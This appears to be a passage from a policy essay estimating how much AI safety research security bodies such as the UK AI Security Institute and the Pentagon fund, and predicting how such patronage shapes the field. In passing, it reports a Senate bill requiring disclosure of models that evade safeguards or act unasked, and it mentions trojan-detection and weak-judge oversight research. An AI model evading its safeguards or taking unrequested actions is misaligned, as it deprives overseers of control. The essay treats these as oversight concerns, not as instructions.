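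The British and American governments both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, but for nearly opposite reasons. Kyle wanted to bring the British institute closer to the security services. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been "used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. Yet he also wanted the American centre to do security work by looking for threats in American and foreign systems.

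In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". He wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants the government to keep testing advanced models and so had reason to stress continuity. Carvao (2025), at Harvard's Kennedy School, thought the new name marked a real turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Both could be right, because an office can keep its testing staff while its minister changes what they look for. Comparing the models and risks the office tested before and after June 2025 would provide better evidence than either interpretation of the name.

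### The Pentagon as a customer

The largest sums the Pentagon has recently promised AI companies are for using their products. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that in 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers of advanced AI. In May 2026 it agreed with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their systems on its classified networks. It left out Anthropic after a dispute over the company's limits on military use.

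None of this is research funding, but a customer of that size can ask for safety measures as a condition of sale. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report who has access to their models, any thefts or sabotage, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for. Companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident and seven days to report worrying behaviour by a model. They would also pay for any research needed to detect such behaviour.

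The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, also put the responsibility on the companies, saying they must be "careful and thoughtful" about models that people could turn into weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). President Trump had just ordered the creation of an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in which companies would take part. Further research money may come from DARPA and IARPA, where other programmes are looking to continue TrojAI's work, according to Reese and colleagues.

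### How much of the field's money this is

Any estimate of the security bodies' share of AI safety funding depends on several guesses, because companies do not account for safety research separately and programme budgets are often hard to find. The estimate below is for a typical year in 2025–2026. It includes the British institute as a security body and excludes CAISI, which mostly tests models.

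The British grants are the best documented. The Alignment Project's total is £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other companies and charities paid some of the remaining £21.4 million, so the public share was perhaps between £10 million and £21 million. Adding £4 million for the Systemic Safety Grants and an assumed £2 million to £5 million for the Challenge Fund gives £16 million to £30 million. Over two years, at $1.34 to the pound, that is about $11 million to $20 million a year.

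| Source of money | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's grants | $11m | $20m | Mostly published awards |
| UK institute's own research | $20m | $40m | 100 technical staff at an assumed £150,000–£300,000 each |
| US defence and intelligence programmes | $20m | $80m | Assumes two to four programmes at $10m–$20m each |
| **Security bodies** | **$51m** | **$140m** | |
| Companies' own research | $300m | $1,000m | Assumes 300 to 1,000 researchers at $1m each, with computing |
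| Philanthropy | $100m | $300m | Assumed |
| Civilian science agencies | $15m | $45m | Assumes 1–3% of NSF's new calls |
| **Everyone else** | **$415m** | **$1,345m** | |

*NSF Unveils $1.5B in Science & Engineering Funding* (Jamison, 2026) reports $1.5 billion in new research calls across all of science. The figure for civilian agencies starts from this amount, but NSF did not set aside a fixed share of it for AI safety.

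If the security bodies' funding is at the low end of its range and everyone else's is at the high end, their share of the total is 51 / (51 + 1,345), or about 4 per cent. In the opposite case, it is 140 / (140 + 415), or 25 per cent. The midpoints of the two ranges give about 10 per cent. Counting the British institute as an ordinary civilian agency would halve the midpoint estimate to about 5 per cent.

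Company spending creates most of the uncertainty, and better accounts would only partly reduce it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is both product improvement and safety work, so one accountant might count the whole cost as safety spending and another might count none of it. The Pentagon's four large contracts, worth up to $800 million, buy access to models rather than safety research, so including them would misleadingly make the security bodies look dominant.

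A professor or a small non-profit might care more about the money that outsiders can apply for. Excluding the companies' internal research and the British institute's own staff, the security bodies provide $31 million to $100 million a year and other funders provide $115 million to $345 million. The security bodies' share is therefore between 8 and 47 per cent, or about 22 per cent using the midpoints of both ranges. This is far below ARPA's share of American AI funding in the 1960s, but it is enough to matter to a university group choosing its next project. Much of the American money is closed to researchers without the right citizenship or clearance, so the security bodies' share of the funding open to a foreign university would be quite different from their share of the funding open to an American defence contractor.

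## What the history predicts for AI safety research paid for by security bodies

Security bodies probably provide about a tenth of the money for AI safety research, and about a fifth of what outside researchers can apply for. The history of military patronage suggests several effects of this funding. Each prediction below comes with an observation that would count against it. Without one, a prediction could fit every outcome and be as hard to refute as Forman's remark about physicists' illusion of autonomy.

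Several of the tests need a comparison group, and the UK AI Security Institute already has one. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 proposals reached the final stage of its Alignment Project and 60 won grants. The 41 unfunded proposals are the kind of evidence that historians of the Office of Naval Research lack. If the teams behind them do the same research anyway, the institute's money changed little.

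### A larger share, a stronger influence

A funder that supplies more of a field's money should have more influence on which questions the field studies, because researchers who dislike the terms have fewer other sources of funding. Oceanographers needed the Navy's ships, but American University could drop its Army institute and keep its social scientists.

Laboratories' dependence on security bodies probably rises faster than those bodies' share of funding. If a laboratory has three equal grants, drawn at random from all the money available, and security bodies supply 22 per cent of that money, the chance that all three grants come from them is 0.22³, or about 1 per cent. If they supply three quarters, as ARPA did for AI in the 1960s, the chance is 0.75³, or 42 per cent. Real grants are not independent, since a laboratory that has pleased one sponsor tends to go back to it, so both figures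 are too low, but the difference between them would still be large.

Security bodies should therefore have little effect on which questions AI safety researchers study overall, but a strong effect in the few places where they dominate funding. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* reports, for example, that Carnegie Mellon gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Defense Department. Researchers could test the prediction by ranking the subfields of AI safety by the share of their grants that comes from security bodies, then measuring how far each subfield's papers move towards the subject of a new call for proposals within three years. If subfields with a small share move as far as those with a large share for the same money, the prediction is wrong.

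The test must also check whether the funder or the researchers changed direction first, because a funder that follows academic trends can look influential when its calls for proposals and the papers change at about the same time. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* draws on 7,187 Pentagon funding documents from 2007 to 2023, in which new techniques tended to appear shortly after academics had made them popular. The documents shifted from control theory to network science around 2012, and later to AI. Until about 2020, Pentagon officials considered deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, too fragile for military use, and several calls for proposals barred applicants from using it.

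### Topics with a customer in government

A programme manager finds it easier to pay for research when some official wants the result. Officials in security agencies want research on attacks on AI models and on the misuse of AI to build weapons. Research on how AI affects jobs has no such backers there, though a labour ministry might care about it. Research on the state's own abuse of AI is even harder to fund, because it might embarrass the agencies that would pay for it. The Navy was in this position with research on underwater noise and whales, and the research did not get done. Research on attacks and weapons will therefore probably grow faster than research on jobs or state abuse.

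The early American evidence fits the historical pattern. In March 2025 the Pentagon ended all its funding for social science, stopping 91 studies, according to a *Science* report quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs*. The philosopher Nicholas Evans lost three Pentagon projects that spring, including an Army-funded study of how predictions about AI influence defence policy (Evans, 2025, *Save the Minerva Research Initiative — Again*). The Pentagon has also been slow to staff the office that oversees its responsible use of AI, which had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to GAO, Congress's auditor (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

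British spending is more ambiguous. The institute and its partners have put £27 million into alignment, while its grants for research on how AI affects systems such as health care and energy total about £4 million, as Cummings reports. But alignment has no obvious customer in the police or the army either, so the institute has not simply followed demand for ordinary security work.

Research on attacks against AI models would grow over the next few years whoever paid for it, because so many organisations now depend on AI. A fair test of the prediction therefore compares researchers who have security grants with researchers who have civilian ones. The prediction fails if work on jobs and state abuse grows as quickly in the first group as in the second.

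Agendas written for security could also influence other research. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), researchers from RAND, Redwood Research and several companies asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank the most important and cost-effective work. The results fall under four themes: policy foundations, cooperation between government and companies, security engineering, and control of AI agents under attack. None of the themes is jobs, which is to be expected in a security agenda. The agenda would narrow the field only if funders used it to set priorities for AI safety in general.

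### New words for old questions

Myers found that it takes a lot of money to make scientists change direction, but they can reword a proposal in an afternoon. AI safety researchers will therefore probably respond to security funding as oceanographers responded to Navy funding, by describing their projects as relevant to the funder. Their grant summaries will use many more security terms, while the methods and references in their papers stay much the same. If the methods and references change as much as the summaries, researchers are changing their questions and the prediction is wrong.

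One proposal already seems to give an old idea a new name. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) suggests that developers write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model, and later report any event that weakens a claim in it. Engineers have long written "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The new name may reflect a sincere concern with national security, since the proposal copies incident rules from nuclear power and aviation, but it would also help win funding from an official who has no budget for safety.

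AI researchers could copy a study design from economics. *Science under Threat* (2026) concerns the lists of forbidden words, such as "diversity" and "climate change", that American agencies began to enforce in grant applications. Its method is to compare scholars at institutions that rely heavily on NSF with scholars at institutions that do not, before and after enforcement began. This works well in economics because economists circulate drafts early. AI researchers do too, so someone could look for security terms in their drafts before and after February 2025, when the British institute changed its name.

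### Which projects go first in a cut

When money is short, officials are likely to drop the work whose use is hardest to explain to a superior. The Army's figures for 1970, which GAO printed in an appendix, show this pattern. Of the 64 projects the Army disqualified under Section 203, 21 were in physics, 21 in chemistry and 17 in mathematics. None were in materials science, where the Army had 134 active projects and where military uses, such as better alloys, are easy to explain.

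On this reasoning, alignment theory will lose its funding before research on attacks does. The general budget is moving in that direction. Griffin (2026), in *Pentagon Cuts Basic Research 5% as Defense AI Budget Hits $13.4 Billion*, reports that the defence authorisation for fiscal 2026 cut support for basic research at universities by nearly 5 per cent while giving AI and autonomous systems their own budget line.

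The best-known recent cut, to the Minerva Research Initiative, fits the pattern less well. Minerva was the Pentagon's main social science programme and cost about $30 million. Officials tried to end it in 2020, as WGBH's *As the War on Terror Winds Down, the Pentagon Cuts Social Science* (2020) describes, and succeeded in 2025. Yet it is easy to explain why an army would study extremism. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that the department "does not do climate change crap", which suggests that the programme's political reputation counted for more than its distance from use. The Air Force research office also worried about political reputation half a century earlier, when it wanted a guarantee that a study would not invite attack from Congress or the press.

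Alignment theory can help show whether funders cut research because it is far from practical use or because it is politically exposed, since it is far from use but not especially partisan. If the next round of cuts hits theory first, distance from use is the better explanation. If theory survives while work on bias or disinformation is cut, political exposure is the better explanation. Cuts that followed the reviewers' scores would count against both.

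### When the money stops suddenly

Gross and colleagues found that young scientists funded by the Pentagon in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, often for industry. Young researchers have little to fall back on when a grant ends, and companies want their skills. The same should happen in AI safety, probably faster, because AI companies hire people for this work.

*Before the Exodus* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports that barely half of the young US scientists it surveyed said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier. But people often stay in jobs they mean to leave, and the survey covers science in general, not people who lost a security grant. A proper test would compare early-career researchers whose security grants ended without warning with others whose grants continued. If the two groups are equally likely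 to be working for companies two years later, the prediction fails.

A nuclear physicist who joined an electronics firm in 1971 usually had to give up nuclear physics, but an alignment researcher who joins an AI company may keep the same question and get better access to models. Universities would still lose teachers, and the results would have a different owner. Babina and colleagues found that companies seek control of the research they fund, so some papers might not be made public even if the work continued.

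### Broad grants and fixed targets

An expert programme manager can notice an unexpected result and pay someone to pursue it, while a contractor with a fixed target has to concentrate on meeting it. Time-sharing and computer graphics came out of IPTO's loosely managed grants. The Army's self-driving vehicle project, which had negotiated milestones, produced much less that others could use. Broad funding should therefore produce more general knowledge in AI safety too.

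Two current programmes offer a rough comparison. Teams in IARPA's TrojAI programme worked towards leaderboard scores, and their detectors often became too closely fitted to one round. UK AISI set few limits on method, and *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* invited proposals on problems outside its own list. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris won a grant to study what happens when designers deliberately make an AI system forget things. The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli won another for a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which could help developers predict what kind of model they will get.

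One could test this prediction in 2031 by counting how often researchers in other fields use each programme's results, and how often anyone applies them to kinds of model that did not exist when the grants began. The prediction fails if TrojAI's data and methods turn out to be more widely useful relative to their funding.

This is the least certain of the predictions. The speech recognition tests of the 1980s had narrow targets but still produced methods that spread widely, and theory spreads more easily than a detector regardless of who funds it. A better experiment would give matched teams the same problem under two kinds of grant, but no agency seems to have tried this.

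### An alignment theory project under Section 203

Suppose a computer scientist asks for three years' funding to study how a weak judge can supervise a stronger AI system. The work belongs to computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a notice of the British funding call, lists that subject as a priority.

The project starts from a known technique. One AI system claims that a million-step calculation gives a certain answer, and a second system disputes it. The judge cannot repeat a million steps, so it asks both systems what the calculation looks like halfway through. If they disagree, their dispute lies in the first half, and if they agree, it lies in the second. Each round halves the disputed section, and after 20 rounds only one step is left, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The judge checks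 that step itself. The scientist wants to know whether anything similar works for questions that do not break into checkable steps, such as whether a research plan is dangerous.

A plain relevance statement would be that the work may help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. This statement would probably fail under Section 203 for both common reasons GAO found. Civilian agencies already fund complexity theory, and the research is far from use, because someone would first have to turn a theorem into a procedure, use the procedure to train a model, and build the model into a military system.

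The scientist could also write a second statement for the same project. It might explain that a commander needs to check the advice of an AI planning system without repeating the whole analysis. "Command control" was one of the nine functions on ONR's list in 1970, and the claim is true. The likely results are:

| Test | Plain statement | Command-and-control statement |
|---|---|---|
| Section 203, as the Chief of Naval Research applied it to physics | Fails | Probably fails, since the work is still several steps from use |
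| Section 203, as ARPA applied it | Doubtful | Passes, since one potential military use is enough |
| GAO's own standard, a "traceable, significant, logical connection" to the mission | Fails | Could go either way |
| Section 204, the weaker law of October 1970 | Probably passes | Passes |
| The Alignment Project's test of relevance | Passes | Passes |

GAO set out its standard in an audit of the Air Force research office. The office classed about half of its projects as "pioneering", meaning that nobody could forecast their usefulness with any certainty. The alignment project would have belonged in that class.

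The voting rule could matter as much as the wording. If each of seven panel members independently has a 20 per cent chance of finding a project irrelevant, the panel rejects it 79 per cent of the time under the Air Force's one-objection rule, but only about 3 per cent of the time if rejection requires a majority.

The project does well under the British test because supervising AI systems is directly part of the institute's mission. That result depends on how ministers define the mission. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* described the renamed institute as limited to harms with "a clear perpetrator", such as cyberattacks and fraud. The institute's later grants contradict this description, but if a future minister adopted it, the project would fail the test, because there is no perpetrator when a model pursues a goal nobody intended.

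Even a successful rewording can change the research later. If the sponsor acts on the second statement and asks for a demonstration on a planning system after 18 months, the scientist will spend much of the grant on supply schedules, which do break into checkable steps, and may never reach the harder question. If the sponsor asks only for papers, the work can go ahead as planned. The relevance statements would be identical in both cases, so the milestones are better evidence of the sponsor's influence.

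### The argument over "safety" and "security"

Critics of security funding mostly fear that it leaves out harms other than attacks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told UKAuthority that the British government still needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. He said it had promised to tackle some of the risks it was now dropping.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who renamed the institute, replied to this kind of criticism in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of the department were dealing with bias, including through a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. According to an official statement published by UK Parliament, the new name reflects priorities the team had "always focussed on". The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes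 the mandate as broader than before, covering both safety and security.

A budget table could settle much of this dispute. If British public spending on research into bias, jobs and inequality held steady after February 2025, the government divided the work between offices, as Kyle claimed. If spending fell, the critics were right that the field had narrowed.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but drop its standards. Their model is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and Manhattan Project veteran who thought experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a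 year per million people, close to the risks of ordinary life. Khlaaf and West argue that nobody has agreed on such a limit for AI, and that talk of an arms race with China lets companies put unproven systems into military use.

They want military AI to meet the safety standards that the armed services already apply to other equipment, and they blame technologists for weakening those standards. A defence agency that paid for research on them would therefore be addressing their criticism. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf also calls for evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships", which is difficult for an institute whose grant programme is partly funded by companies.

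Defenders argue that a security mission brings money, skilled staff and protection from political change. The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Rationale for U.S. Funded Academic Research* credits university research with GPS, lithium batteries and night-vision goggles. Armed forces wanted all of these, so the list is weak evidence about subjects they do not want. The British figures are more relevant. The Alignment Project opened with over £15 million five months after the institute changed its name, and later grew to £27 million, though companies, charities and other governments supplied part of that.

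A security label gives research only partial political protection. The British and American institutes survived under leaders who did not want "safety" in the name, but Minerva closed even though it was inside the Pentagon and had a defence purpose. The label seems to protect the topics that current leaders regard as security matters, and those leaders change every few years.

### What has changed since 1945

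Companies now spend far more on AI safety than governments do. A physicist who turned down Navy money in 1950 had few other sources of funding, but an AI safety researcher can often join a company, which weakens any security body's influence over the field. Company spending also means that a security body can sometimes widen the agenda by paying for theory that no company would fund because it will not improve a product.

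The funder no longer owns what researchers study. The Navy paid for oceanographers' ships and ARPA bought computers for its laboratories, but the most capable AI models belong to companies, and the Pentagon is only a customer. In September 2026 it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A university group with a defence grant to study a particular model could lose access because of a dispute it has no part in. Groups that want to avoid this will probably study smaller models that anyone can download, as TrojAI's teams did, and their results may not hold for the largest models. Companies can therefore influence the research agenda by granting or refusing access, without funding any research.

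Vincent also reports that the Pentagon has begun to use versions of advanced models tuned for military work. Researchers without clearances are unlikely to see how those versions fail. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was discussing secret safety measures with companies in August 2026. Those researchers are unlikely to see how these measures fail either.

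AI research is also more international than American physics was in 1950. Applicants to the Alignment Project came from 42 countries. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a quarter of scientifically active researchers with American doctorates in science and engineering leave the United States within 15 years, and that the rate is higher in AI. A rule that only citizens may see the data, like the Navy's in the 1950s, would now exclude more of the people who could find a mistake. Shvadron and colleagues also found that American technology continues to benefit from the work of those who leave, a benefit that presumably depends on their being able to publish.

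### Remedies and their record

Publication rights have the best record of any safeguard and cost the least. They worked well in ONR's early contracts with universities. Today, Carnegie Mellon normally accepts military funding only if it carries no restrictions on publication, and most restricted work goes to separate units. Such rules don't affect which questions get funded. They also need to be in the contract from the start, because a sponsor may add restrictions later, as the Army did to its social scientists after Project Camelot embarrassed it. In AI safety, there is sometimes good reason to delay publication, because a paper on how to break a widely used model helps attackers until the company fixes it. A fixed delay would deal with that better than giving the sponsor a general right to refuse publication.

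Civilian peer review has helped patrons choose good projects but has not protected those projects afterwards. The National Academy of Sciences rated the Army's work on Riemann surfaces highly, and the Army dropped it in 1970. Minerva was also dropped, although Evans says a 2020 National Academies review found its research to be of high quality and useful to the department. Evans had lost his own grants and was arguing for the programme's return. Reviewers can judge whether the science is good, but a patron that wants to leave a subject is deciding on other grounds.

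An intermediary is an organisation that takes a patron's money and chooses or carries out the research itself. John Foster objected in 1969 that a civilian middleman would not know what the services needed. His objection has some force for applied work, but an alignment theorist has less to learn from military briefings than a radar engineer does. Intermediaries have a mixed record. RAND's mathematicians published their work on game theory in an ordinary academic series. The Special Operations Research Office took on tasks that the Army set, and after 1969 its staff continued in an organisation less visible to academics. An intermediary seems to help when it can choose its own questions and publish the answers. Otherwise, it mainly separates the sponsor from the public.

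Having several funders does the most to protect a field's range of questions, because a project that one patron rejects can go to another. This helped even under military patronage, when the Air Force took on astrophysics that NSF could not afford. The protection depends on the funders choosing projects separately. The Alignment Project has more than a dozen backers, including CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that is paying for four of the projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). But the proposals seem to have gone through a single selection run by the British institute, so the other backers probably did not separately consider teams that its reviewers turned down.

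In the United States the natural second funder is NSF, but it is in poor condition. By January 2026 the government had cancelled or suspended 1,996 NSF grants, according to *Science under Threat*. In late April the administration removed every member of NSF's board, after months in which the agency had awarded new grants very slowly (Brennan Center, 2026, *The Cost of the Trump Administration’s Attacks on Research Funding*). An American researcher who wants to study the state's own use of AI will probably have to ask a charity or a foreign government for funding.
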